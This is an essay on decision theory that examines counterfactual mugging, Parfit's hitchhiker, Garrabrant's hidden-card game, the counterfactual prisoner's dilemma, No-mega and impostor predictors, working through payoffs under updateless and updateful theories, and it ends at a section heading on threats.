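Decision theorists now mostly discuss a harsher version, which Yudkowsky gave in a 2009 post about problems his own theory couldn't solve. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a reference page on the LessWrong wiki, quotes it. The traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver is Paul Ekman, a perfectly selfish psychologist who is extremely good at reading small movements of the face. He will take the traveller to town if the traveller will give him $100 from a cash machine when they arrive. If a traveller who won't pay says "yes", Ekman sees that he is lying and drives off. Yudkowsky's longer treatment from 2016, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, raises the fare to $1,000.

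Causal and evidential decision theorists would both refuse to pay once in town, for the same reasons they refuse Omega, so Ekman leaves both in the desert. An FDT agent in town reasons that when it spoke to Ekman, it was forecasting its own behaviour by modelling the decision procedure it is now using. If the procedure returns "pay" in town, it also returned "pay" in the forecast, so the agent could truthfully tell Ekman it would pay.

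Let L be what the rescue is worth to the traveller in dollars, C the fare, and a the probability that the driver reads him correctly, whether or not he is trustworthy. A trustworthy traveller pays only if the driver takes him, so the two policies are worth

payer: a(L − C)

refuser: (1 − a)L.

If the traveller values his life at a million dollars and the fare is $100, paying is the better policy once the driver predicts correctly about 50.003% of the time. Almost any skill at reading faces is enough, because the traveller values his life so much more than the fare.

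Refusing looks like the better policy if we count only people who reach town. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time and meets 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers. He brings 990 payers and ten refusers to town, and each of those ten ends up $100 richer than any payer. But this comparison leaves out the 990 refusers who died in the desert.

Paying is a known loss here, as it is on tails in Nesov's problem. The driver also profits if the petrol costs him less than $100. But few people would say he exploits the traveller, who has bought his life at a low price. The driver is like the baker whose customers gain from their policy of buying bread. So a known loss isn't enough to show that an agent has been exploited, even when the money goes to someone who planned to collect it.

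### Who receives the benefit

The traveller who pays in town is alive because of his policy, whereas Nesov's payer has gained nothing from its policy. Abram Demski draws a distinction of this kind in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In an *all-upside* case, choosing by policy makes the agent better off in the situation where it has to choose. In a *mixed-upside* case, the gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which the version making the choice no longer believes exist.

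Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a relative of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction before choosing. If the agent does this and then treats the prediction as fixed, it will take both boxes, and a predictor that knows how the agent reasons will have left the opaque box empty. An agent that settles on one box without first working out the prediction gets the million. Demski's example of a mixed-upside case is counterfactual mugging. A LessWrong overview of the mugging also classifies it this way and contrasts it with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

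It isn't obvious, though, how paying in town benefits the man who pays. He has already been rescued, and keeping the $100 won't put him back in the desert. A commenter under Demski's post raised a similar doubt, arguing that the gains go to a different possible self in both kinds of case. For the commenter, the cases differ in what happens to an agent that acts otherwise. An agent that refuses Omega on tails still exists and keeps its $100. In an all-upside case, acting otherwise rules out the situation the agent is in. If the driver never errs, for instance, no traveller ever reaches the cash machine and refuses.

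Demski accepted the suggestion and restated it in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, a commitment rules out some possibilities and is definitely an improvement. In a mixed-upside case, the agent takes a gamble, and whether the gamble is good depends on its prior. With Nesov's stakes and a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is profitable on average only if the agent gives heads a probability of more than one in 101. An agent whose prior gave heads one chance in 200 would lose $49.50 on average by being a payer. Parfit's hitchhiker has no such threshold if the driver is infallible, because trustworthy travellers live and the others die, whatever their priors. If the driver can make mistakes, the outcome depends partly on luck, and a traveller who would refuse to pay but whom the driver misreads does best, so the case is purely all-upside only when the prediction is perfect.

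A decision theory could handle one kind of case without the other. Demski gave the example of asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal that did well in all-upside cases but didn't pay in mixed ones, and thought the reverse combination unlikely. Someone can therefore pay the driver and refuse Omega without contradiction.

### The card that is better kept hidden

In 2018, Garrabrant published a card game with the mugging's mixed-upside structure but no mugger. In the version in *Embedded Agency*, Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability q that the card is high. Alice loses q² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants Bob to think it's low. Bob loses q² dollars if the card is low and (1 − q)² dollars if it is high.

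Bob's losses give him a reason to be honest. If he really believes that the card is high with probability r, his expected loss from stating q is

(1 − r)q² + r(1 − q)²,

which is smallest when q = r. He is also good at working out how Alice thinks, but he sits in another room and can't read her face. They play only once, and Alice has a low card.

If Alice shows a low card, Bob states a probability of zero that it is high and she loses nothing, so hiding it can only cost her money. But Bob knows how Alice reasons. If she would show a low card, he can infer from her silence that the card is high, and he states a probability of one. She would then lose a dollar whenever she was dealt a high card. Her four possible policies cost her the following amounts.

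| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low, hide high | 0¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ |
| Show both | 0¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ |
| Hide low, show high | 0¢ | 100¢ | 50¢ |
| Hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Any policy that treats the two cards differently lets Bob work out which one she has. Hiding both leaves him at one half, so Alice loses a quarter of a dollar with either card. The general reason is that Bob's stated probability averages one half over the two cards, however much Alice reveals, provided that he understands her policy. Since the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance,

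average loss = ¼ + variance of q.

Alice can't lower Bob's average estimate, but she can stop it from varying. Showing him a low card lowers q to zero in that branch but raises it to one in the other, and she loses more from the increase than she gains from the decrease.

A low card here corresponds to tails. Alice gives up 25 cents by staying silent, and only the Alice who was dealt a high card benefits, losing 25 cents instead of a dollar. *Embedded Agency* rightly calls the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The stakes are less generous, since sacrificing 25 cents in one branch saves 75 cents in the other, whereas Omega offers a hundred times what it asks for. An updateful Alice who looks at her low card and shows it makes the same choice as an agent who refuses to pay Omega, and her policy loses her an extra 25 cents on average.

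According to the LessWrong overview, Garrabrant prefers the card game to the original counterfactual mugging because nobody in it has invented an offer to get money out of Alice. Omega can seem to be playing a trick, whereas Alice's problem comes from her own wish to keep a secret. People take similar losses to keep secrets in ordinary life. For example, a government may refuse to say whether it has spied on a particular person, even when it hasn't and a denial would save it some embarrassment. If it denied every false story, its silence about the others would confirm them.

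The game also changes who looks exploited. If Alice shows low cards, Bob always knows what she has and loses nothing. If she hides both high and low cards, he has to say one half and loses 25 cents. Showing low cards therefore leaves Bob 25 cents better off on average and Alice 25 cents worse off. If exploitation requires an opponent who profits, the updateful Alice, who shows low cards, is the one who looks exploited. The Alice who stays silent takes a known loss when she has a low card, but nobody gains from it.

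Another difference from Nesov's problem is that Alice's best policy doesn't depend on an even chance of each card. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that the chance of a high card is p. Alice loses p² on average if she always hides her card and p if she shows low cards, so always hiding is better for every p strictly between zero and one. Demski described mixed-upside gains as going to other selves and as depending on the prior. In the card game, the gains do go to another self, but hiding is better for any such prior that the players share.

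All of this depends on Bob's ability to predict Alice. If he is instead naive and says one half whenever he doesn't see a card, Alice should show every low card and hide every high one, for an average loss of 12.5 cents. Someone who finds it silly to hide a low card in a single game may be imagining an opponent like this. But an ordinary person could play Bob's part by noticing that people with nothing to hide usually show it, and being suspicious of those who don't. Economists who study disclosure call the result *unravelling*, and it is one reason why buyers distrust a seller who won't let them inspect the goods.

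A refuser can still say that Alice, holding a low card, should show it and save 25 cents, and the game gives no new answer to this. But it does remove the suspicion that paying is wise only in a puzzle built to reward it, because a policy of concealment protects damaging facts only if it also covers harmless ones.

### Asking for money on both faces

In the mugging and the card game, the agent that takes the loss never receives the benefit. Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called cousin_it independently thought of a variant, the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, in which the agent that takes the loss can also receive the benefit. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 either way. It then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With a perfect predictor, the four policies give these results.

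| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$9,900 | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay on tails only | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The row for paying only on tails has the same figures as the payer's results in Nesov's problem. The new case combines two muggings on a single toss, one with heads and tails swapped. An agent that always pays accepts both gambles. Each one pays out when the other loses, so the agent makes $9,900 however the coin lands.

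An agent that never pays finishes $9,900 behind one that always pays, whichever way the coin lands. By that comparison, it is the refuser who suffers a sure loss here. In the original problem, a refuser at least came out ahead when the coin landed tails.

The name comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray. Lewis (1979) described a version in which a prisoner who informs on his partner keeps $1,000. If he declines, he gets nothing for it, but his partner receives a million dollars. Omega's two-sided game has the same structure, with the heads and tails versions of one agent as the partners, and $100 and $10,000 as the sums. When Omega asks the agent to pay on tails, it has already made its prediction about heads. Whatever that prediction was, the agent can keep $100 by refusing.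 The same is true on heads, but an agent that refuses for this reason whichever way the coin lands gets $0.

An agent that sees heads would do best if it refused now but would have paid on tails, because it would then get $10,000. In the table, that policy loses $100 when the coin lands tails. An agent also can't arrive at it by reasoning "I know how the coin landed, so I'll keep my money", because it would reason the same way on tails. It would have to be built to treat heads and tails differently, and with an even prior it would make $4,950 less on average than an agent that always pays.

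Leong rewrote the case in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* to make the harm of refusing more vivid. He was arguing against the view that an agent should stop caring about possible worlds once it has observed that they are not actual. Omega tosses the coin, predicts what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains the arrangement and asks for $1. After the agent decides, Omega opens the envelope and, if it predicted a refusal, does $1 million of damage to the agent. Whichever way the coin lands, an agent that always pays loses $1, while one that never pays suffers $1 million of damage.

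One reader said that he would refuse, since the self that Omega would punish doesn't exist. Another replied that the first reader would evidently have said the same had the coin landed the other way, so Omega would correctly predict his refusal and actually punish him. The first reader's argument is the refuser's reply to Nesov's problem, but it no longer works here because the damage happens in the actual branch. A different commenter pointed out that the new figures also turn Omega's offer into something like extortion. There may be separate reasons for resisting threats, so the version with rewards is a cleaner test.

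### From the two-sided case back to Nesov's

The argument from the two-sided case to paying in general is roughly this.

1. An agent that ignores branches it knows are not actual refuses on both faces and gets $0 for certain.
2. An agent that takes those branches into account pays on both faces and gets $9,900 for certain.
3. A way of choosing that leaves the agent worse off in every branch is a bad one.
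4. So an agent should take branches into account even when it knows they are not actual, as the policy view requires.

The LessWrong overview reports step 4 as the lesson people have drawn from the case. The error is in step 1, because an agent can pay on both faces while caring only about its own branch. On tails, it knows that Omega has predicted what it would have done on heads. It may think it would have answered the same way on heads, because the colour or face of a coin makes no difference to how it reasons. In that case, its payment now is evidence that Omega predicted payment and that the agent itself will receive $10,000 in the actual world. It would have the same sort of reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

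Let m be the agent's estimate of the chance that its answers on the two faces match. Paying has an expected value of m × $10,000 − $100, and refusing has an expected value of (1 − m) × $10,000, so paying is better if m is above 50.5%. An evidential decision theorist who is reasonably confident in its own consistency will therefore pay on both faces and collect $9,900, although it updates on the coin and would refuse Omega in Nesov's problem. A causal decision theorist will refuse on both, since its choice cannot affect a prediction Omega has already made. So the two-sided case, as Leong first stated it, separates causal from evidential theories but not updateful from updateless ones.

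The problem is harder for the evidential agent when the two requests are unequal. Suppose Omega asks for $1 on heads and $9,000 on tails, with the same $10,000 reward. Always paying still guarantees a profit, of $9,999 on heads and $1,000 on tails. But an agent asked for $9,000 may well doubt that its answer says much about whether it would have paid $1. If it thinks it would have paid the dollar anyway, it will refuse on tails. And if it foresees on heads that it would have refused to pay $9,000, it has no reason to pay the dollar either. This agent gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, because it relied on its two answers matching, and with unequal amounts they no longer do. A policy-level agent compares whole policies, so it doesn't need its answers to match.

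That is an advantage of choosing by policy, but it isn't enough to justify paying in Nesov's problem. A refuser could adopt the modest rule of never following a policy if another policy would do better in every branch. This rule excludes the policy of never paying in the two-sided game, whether the amounts are equal or unequal. It doesn't exclude either policy in Nesov's problem, because neither is better in both branches.

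To get from the modest rule to paying, the agent has to weigh a gain in one branch against a loss in another, using the probabilities it had before the toss. Those probabilities matter even in the two-sided game if they are lopsided enough. An agent that gave heads a probability above 100 in 101 would do better by paying only on tails, since it would almost always collect $10,000 without being charged. If the coin then landed tails, this agent would be in the same position as Nesov's payer, $100 poorer with no reward coming and only its old probabilities to justify the payment.

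## Predictors that reward paying and predictors that reward refusing

A critic can accept the payer's arithmetic and still say it proves nothing, because payers do well on average only in the sense that Omega happens to favour agents that give money away, and another predictor might favour agents that refuse. The charge of exploitation has the following steps.

1. On tails, the payer gives up $100 and gets nothing in return.
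2. On heads, Omega gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would do this.
3. An agent that gives up money for nothing is exploitable, so Omega is rewarding agents for being exploitable.
4. A reward for being exploitable is no evidence that being exploitable is rational.
5. So the payer's higher average is no evidence that paying is rational.

This argument shows at most that the $4,950 alone can't justify paying, not that paying is irrational. Step 3 is the easiest to attack, because the payer fails only the known-loss test out of the four, and the traveller who pays his driver fails it too. But a critic can replace "exploitable" with "willing to pay on tails" and keep the rest. Step 4 then amounts to the claim that rewarding a trait doesn't make it rational, which philosophers were already making about Newcomb's problem in the 1970s.

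### Rewards for irrationality

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem usually leave much richer than people who take both. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, denied that this counts against taking both. They wrote that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people for predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". On this view, the two-boxer never had a chance of getting the million, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally.

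David Lewis, who also favoured taking both boxes, argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million for anyone it expects to choose irrationally by the one-boxer's standard, EDT. If taking one box is irrational, then people who do so get the million, which makes it excellent news and therefore rational. The same goes for taking both. If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is worth $1,000 more and taking one box is irrational. Each case leads to a contradiction, so a predictor could reward this kind of irrationality only by surprise. Lewis called the dispute a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the same argument, agrees that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't settle whether CDT is correct.

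An agent that chooses by policy will likewise refuse to pay if its prior contains a predictor that rewards refusing often and generously enough to make refusing the best policy. A predictor that rewards policies can therefore leave the agent poorer than a rival in some branches, but not on average according to its own prior. If that prior was badly wrong, the agent can still be poorer on average according to the true odds.

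Greene notes that Gibbard and Harper also described the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theorists end up poor in that version too. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2021), a one-boxer called Erica saw an empty box, while her friend Fred saw a full one. She argues that they weren't making the same choice because they had different evidence, so his being richer doesn't show that she was irrational. Such comparisons are fair only between people with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.

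Erica's standard favours the refuser in the mugging because it compares only agents that have heard the same news. Among agents told that the coin landed tails, the refuser ends up $100 richer. A defender of paying has to reject her standard and compare agents from before the toss, which brings back the dispute about whose viewpoint counts.

The most recent version of the charge is in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog that disputes the claim that FDT is right because its followers get the most utility. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes FDT, and a predictor that puts a million dollars in a box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. FDT agents do badly in both cases. FDT's defenders can call the cases unfair, but Bentham's Bulldog replies that Newcomb's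 problem is unfair too, because the contents of a box depend on how someone would choose. If FDT's defenders count only the utility that depends on an agent's decision algorithm, a causal decision theorist can just as well count only the utility that an act causes.

The essay also makes a weaker argument, about a case in which smoking is harmless but a lesion makes people both more likely to smoke and less healthy. Bentham's Bulldog says that EDT agents will be better off on average than FDT agents, because they smoke less and non-smokers are healthier. But if the lesion is equally common among followers of both theories, the EDT agents are no healthier on average and miss the pleasure of smoking. They are better off only if people with the lesion are less likely to follow EDT. The payer's advantage over the refuser is more robust, because it would remain if an experimenter assigned the two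 policies at random before the toss.

### The opposite of Omega

In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, a reader called Caspian described the predictor that the critic's argument needs, named No-mega. No-mega is as honest and accurate as Omega. It explains Nesov's game to you and predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100 and you had never met No-mega. It gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid. It never asks for money or offers you a choice.

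Caspian then put both predictors into one game. You have a magic box with a number p written on it. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p; otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. The two policies have these results.

| What happens | Probability | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega comes out, heads | (1 − p)/2 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Omega comes out, tails | (1 − p)/2 | −$100 | $0 |
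| No-mega comes out | p | $0 | +$10,000 |

The payer's average is 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and the refuser's is 10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only when

4,950(1 − p) > 10,000p,

that is, when p is below about 33%. (A commenter who used a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 got a threshold of 9/29, or about 31%.) If p is 10%, the payer averages $4,455 and the refuser $1,000. If p is 50%, they average $2,475 and $5,000.

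Raising Omega's reward wouldn't raise the threshold much if No-mega matched the increase. With a reward of R and a cost of C, paying is better when p is below (R − C)/(3R − C), a threshold that never exceeds one third. It stays this low because No-mega always rewards refusers, whereas Omega rewards payers only on heads.

Suppose No-mega also tosses a coin and pays refusers only on heads, which removes the advantage. If the two predictors are equally likely, the payer still averages $2,475, but the refuser now averages $2,500. The two rewards cancel, and the $25 difference is the expected loss from the one-in-four chance that the agent meets Omega, sees tails and hands over $100. So an agent that thinks rewards for paying and for refusing are equally likely should keep its money, for much the same reason as an agent that ignores the heads branch.

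When p is 50%, an agent that pays regardless fails one more of the four tests than it does in Nesov's problem. It still takes a known loss when Omega asks for money on tails, and it now also has an expected loss by the prior, since refusing would earn it $2,525 more on average. It still has no sure loss, because it does better than a refuser when Omega's coin lands heads. Only Omega takes money from it, and Omega loses money on average by dealing with payers. A policy-level agent avoids the extra loss by reading the number on the box and becoming a refuser when p is too high. UDT and FDT therefore don't always recommend paying Omega, and Caspian's game is a counterexample only to a rule of always paying.

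Yudkowsky replied to Caspian that he would have no reason to refuse Omega unless he knew about No-mega, so he would get the $10,000 only if No-mega asked what he would do *knowing about No-mega*. This matters if No-mega appears without warning. An agent can have a policy of refusing Omega if it has heard of No-mega and paying otherwise, but No-mega, as Caspian describes it, predicts what the agent would do without having met No-mega. The magic box avoids this problem because anyone who opens it has read the number and knows what might come out.

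### Fair and unfair problems

Many readers feel that No-mega is a cheat. One commenter on Nesov's post said so but admitted having no formal test to tell legitimate problems from illegitimate ones. Decision theorists have tried to provide such a test, mainly in reply to Gibbard and Harper.

Some rewards have nothing to do with how well an agent chooses. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post about Parfit's criticisms of Gauthier, gives the example of a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a low minimum. Stupidity would be an advantage there, but that wouldn't make it rational. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky imagined a being that rewards people with a certain gene, and another that rewards people who list their options in English and pick the last one in alphabetical order. The second being gives nothing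 to someone who picks the same option for a better reason. Newcomb's Omega, he argued, doesn't reward irrational people as such, because it pays everyone who takes one box, however they came to do so.

This suggests that a problem is fair if an agent's payoffs depend only on what it would do, not on which theory it follows. Newcomb's problem is fair, and so is the mugging, since Omega rewards an agent that would pay whichever theory it follows. The case of the government that tortures believers in FDT is unfair, because they couldn't avoid torture by acting differently.

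Passing this test answers part of the exploitation charge, because it shows that Omega doesn't pay people for reasoning badly and that any agent that would hand over the $100 can get the reward. But the test rests on the assumption that it is fair to base payment on what an agent *would* do in other branches, which is what the payer and the refuser disagree about. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, proposed a different standard. By that standard, Newcomb's problem is plainly unfair because the predictor penalises people for picking the option with the best effects in their situation. Anyone who prefers this standard will call Omega's game unfair as well.

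Yudkowsky also argued that you shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone while envying only their choice. He was answering the philosopher James Joyce, who imagines a two-boxer called Rachel talking to a richer one-boxer called Irene. Rachel admits that she would like to be Irene's type, but says she wishes for Irene's options without endorsing her choice. Yudkowsky thought this a poor excuse, since Irene has the million only because of how she chooses. Whether or not the argument works against Rachel, it doesn't apply to a refuser in the tails branch, who has no reason to envy a payer that is $100 poorer. The refuser has reason to envy the payer only in the heads branch, where neither of them makes a choice.

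No-mega also passes the fairness test. It gives $10,000 to every agent that would refuse Omega, whether the agent follows CDT, follows EDT or is stingy. A UDT agent whose policy is to refuse gets the money too. If payoffs are fair when they depend only on what an agent would do, No-mega's offer is as fair as Omega's.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a narrower definition, by which a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". No-mega on its own is unfair by this definition, because it pays for behaviour in someone else's game. But that depends on what we count as part of the dilemma. On heads, Omega also pays for behaviour in a situation the agent isn't in, and we count that situation as part of the dilemma because Nesov presented both branches together. Caspian's box likewise presents both predictors together, so the combined game is fair even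 by the narrower definition.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* sets out conditions that would exclude some problems like No-mega's. The agent must know in advance how the whole situation works, including which simulations of it the predictor might run, and the predictor may use only what the simulated agent does, not the theory behind it. In the post's test case, Newcomb's Revenge, a being named Omicron lets the agent take or leave $1,000, and adds a million if the agent would have taken the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent that understands this takes the money both in the simulation and in reality, and gets $1,001,000. It does badly, getting $1,000 while CDT gets $1,001,000, only if Omicron tricks the simulated agent into thinking it faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

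*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* rules out such tricks because they can favour any theory. In a mirror-image case called Newcomb's Apology, the deception gives FDT $1,001,000 and CDT $1,000. If we give the two cases equal weight, they cancel, and only the fair problems distinguish the theories.

This doesn't rule out No-mega. An agent that opens Caspian's box knows the rules and the value of p beforehand, so it isn't deceived, and the game satisfies the post's conditions. The appeal to symmetry also makes paying harder to defend. If problems that reward opposite behaviour deserve equal weight, a reward for refusing Omega deserves as much weight as a reward for paying, and at equal weight refusing is the better policy. Defending paying requires arguing that the two predictors are *not* equally likely, which is a separate question from fairness.

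### Omega has turned up and No-mega hasn't

The obvious argument for treating Omega and No-mega differently is that the agent has met Omega. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* said that after the meeting, the probability that Omega exists is close to one, while No-mega remains as unlikely as ever. Before the meeting, it might have been sensible to ignore both. *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, puts the odds against meeting Newcomb's predictor at about a million to one and compares the problem to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that it is worth believing in God for the chance of an infinite reward, and critics usually answer that some other god might reward unbelief. Meeting Omega seems to answer the same objection about No-mega, because the agent now has evidence that Omega exists and no such evidence for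 No-mega.

However, another commenter pointed out that the payer isn't supposed to update. *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* turns this into a dilemma. If the agent updates on having met Omega, it should also update on the coin having landed tails, and then it will refuse. If it doesn't update at all, Omega's arrival makes no difference, and the agent has to use the probabilities it gave to Omega and No-mega before it knew anything about either.

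A LessWrong user made the same point in 2020 and concluded that UDT might tell an agent to refuse. In his example, the agent's prior assigns a probability of one half each to Omega and No-mega. Whether the agent should pay then depends on how much it learns before choosing a policy.

| What the agent takes in first | Average if it pays | Average if it refuses | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +$2,475 | +$5,000 | Refuse |
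| Omega is here | +$4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Omega is here and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

With this prior, the agent pays only if it updates on what it learns about Omega but not on what it learns about the coin. Nesov calculated $4,950 this way. One participant in the 2020 discussion admitted that there is no deep reason to treat the two differently, since UDT aims not to update on anything. He defended doing so because it gives people a problem they can solve. If we can add any being we like, we can make UDT recommend anything, including defection or cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so we have to specify which beings a thought experiment contains.

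That is a reasonable rule for testing theories. If a problem stipulates that Omega is the only predictor, an agent following UDT pays, and adding No-mega doesn't refute this. But an agent that meets Omega without having been promised that he is the only predictor needs a reason, from before the meeting, to give Omega more weight than No-mega.

### Can an agent that never updates favour Omega?

A UDT agent often behaves as if it had updated, and another participant in the 2020 discussion used this to defend paying. In his example, an honest sign offers $5 for pressing one of two buttons, and the agent gives a 75% probability to the offer being for the red button and 25% to it being for the green one. If the agent sees that the offer is for green, it presses green, although it still gives the red-button worlds three times as much weight. It can do this because, as with the bookmaker's bet,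 its action in one kind of world has no effect in the other. Perhaps an agent that has met Omega can ignore the worlds with No-mega in the same way.

The comparison fails because No-mega's payment depends on the part of its policy that the agent is now using, which is how it responds when Omega asks for payment after tails. Deciding to pay earns the agent nothing in No-mega's world, whereas deciding to press green changes nothing in the red-button worlds. Meeting Omega does let the agent disregard beings whose actions don't depend on how it answers him. No-mega's payment does depend on that answer, so the agent has to count No-mega's world for the same reason that it counts the world where the coin landed heads.

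The same participant then offered a better argument about the prior itself. Some priors give less weight to worlds that take longer to describe, halving the weight for each extra binary digit in the shortest description. A description of No-mega has to specify a being that looks at a different game, played by a different being, and pays according to what happens there. He first estimated that Omega might take 1,000 digits and No-mega 2,000. After an objection that No-mega needn't run a full simulation, he retreated to an example with 100 extra digits, which would still halve No-mega's weight 100 times.

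An agent that might also meet neither predictor only needs to compare the two predictors' probabilities. Paying is better when No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega, so two extra digits in No-mega's description are enough, because they make it a quarter as likely. But this threshold also depends on the size of the reward. If No-mega offered $10 million, paying would be better only with at least eleven extra digits, and a bigger prize doesn't make the description much longer.

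There is a way to defend paying that relies less on counting digits. Another reader of Nesov's post had joked about MetaOmega, who gives $10,000 to an agent if and only if No-mega would have given it nothing. MetaOmega therefore rewards agents that would pay Omega. With all three in the prior, paying is the better policy when

4,950 × P(Omega) + 10,000 × P(MetaOmega) > 10,000 × P(No-mega).

No-mega and MetaOmega both base their rewards on how the agent responds to Omega, and differ only in whether they reward paying or refusing. If they are equally likely and offer the same amount, their rewards cancel, however large that amount is. That leaves only Omega's own reward, so the agent should pay.

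A critic might answer that we must also consider Omega's mirror image, a being that asks for $100 on tails and, on heads, rewards agents that would have refused it. This being is as easy to describe as Omega and may be just as likely. But if it is honest, it announces its rule, so an agent can refuse it and still pay Omega. (If it lied about its rule, the agent couldn't tell it apart from Omega.) An honest being that wants to penalise agents for paying Omega therefore has to observe Omega's game from outside, and every such being has a counterpart that rewards agents for paying.

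This seems the best reason to give Omega more weight, and it doesn't rely on the fact that he appeared. But it assumes that the agent's prior treats No-mega and MetaOmega alike, which UDT doesn't require. A commenter in the 2020 discussion observed that UDT is much more sensitive to the prior than CDT or EDT. An updateful agent that meets Omega can drop its earlier beliefs about who else might have been there, but a policy-level agent whose prior favoured No-mega will refuse Omega every time they meet, which is the correct choice by that prior.

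## Impostors and blackmailers

Omega loses money on payers on average, so he is a poor example of an exploiter. Critics who say that a payer gives its money to anyone who asks need an example of an opponent who profits. An impostor might profit by claiming to be Omega and never rewarding anyone, and a blackmailer might profit by threatening only people who would give in.

### A stranger who says he is Omega

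In the comments on Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader wrote, "My name is Omega. You may have heard of me," then said that a fair coin had landed tails and asked everybody there for $100. Another reader told him he had forgotten to add that they had good reason to believe him. Elsewhere in the comments, someone pointed out that a payer commits itself only to paying in the situation Nesov described, not to giving $100 to anyone who asks.

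That is a good answer if the agent can recognise the situation, but often it can't be sure. Let s be the share of honest demands among all the demands for $100 that the agent expects by its prior, and suppose that honest and fake demands look alike. Paying costs $100 each time. Because Omega's coin is fair, every honest demand on tails has an equally likely heads branch in which a payer receives $10,000. A fake demand has no such branch. For each demand, the policy of paying is therefore worth

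s × $10,000 − $100,

which is positive only if s is above 1%. If Omega predicts correctly 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 1.25%, because refusers then collect some rewards by mistake and the payer's advantage on heads shrinks to $8,000.

Hardly anyone would believe that 1% of strangers with this story are telling the truth, as the threshold requires. If the share is one in a million, paying loses $99.99 per demand on average. An impostor can also promise any amount, since he will never have to pay it. If he promises $10 million on heads, the threshold falls to 0.001%, and an agent that kept s fixed as the promised reward grew would pay anyone who promised enough. A sensible agent expects liars to promise enormous sums more often than Omega does, so it lowers s as the promise grows.

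### Impostors who come because the agent pays

The share of honest demands also depends on what the agent does. If people know that it pays, and pretending to be Omega takes less than $100 worth of time and trouble, pretending is profitable and more people will try it. Suppose the agent plays one real game with Omega and also meets some impostors, who turn up whichever way Omega's coin lands. If it pays everyone who asks, it gets these results.

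| Impostors per real game | Heads | Tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| 50 | +$5,000 | −$5,100 | −$50 |
| 101 | −$100 | −$10,200 | −$5,150 |

The policy breaks even at 49.5 impostors per game. This is the 1% threshold again, because Omega asks for money only half the time, which makes 0.5 genuine requests out of 50 per game on average. With more than 100 impostors, the agent loses money even when it wins the $10,000. Impostors have no reason to stop at either number, and will keep coming as long as each can expect to collect more than he spends and the agent still has money.

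A policy-level agent would foresee that paying anyone who claims to be Omega attracts impostors, and it has to count the money they would take before it adopts that policy. The impostors don't need to be unusually good at prediction, since a rumour that the agent pays is enough to bring them.

The agent could try to keep its policy secret from everyone except Omega, or it could pay only some of the time. If impersonating Omega costs $20, an agent that pays 19% of demands gives each impostor $19 on average, so nobody has a financial reason to try. If Omega rewards such an agent 19% of the time when the coin lands heads, the policy is worth about $940 per game. But Nesov doesn't say how Omega treats agents that choose at random.

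It would be better to check who is asking. Suppose that one demand in a million is honest and that the real Omega always passes the agent's test. The test can then let through only about one impostor in 10,000 if more than 1% of those who pass are to be honest. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a world where checking would be easy because people know Omega and have long seen him keep such promises. A public record of his rewards would be expensive to fake, since an impostor who gave one reward for every hundred payments he collected would give away as much as he took. The agent would still have to watch for someone who built up a good record and then stopped giving rewards.

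Nesov's problem survives all this because he stipulated that the agent knows Omega to be honest, which makes s equal to 100%. But the policy it supports is narrower than "pay the mugger" suggests. A payer that checks will turn away almost all the strangers a refuser turns away, and the two differ mainly when the real Omega arrives with proof. The original dispute then returns unchanged, because proof that Omega is honest is also proof that the coin landed tails. (Someone who deliberately picked a coin or a digit that he knew would go against the agent belongs with the impostors, even if he reported the result truthfully.)

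### Threats aimed at people who give in

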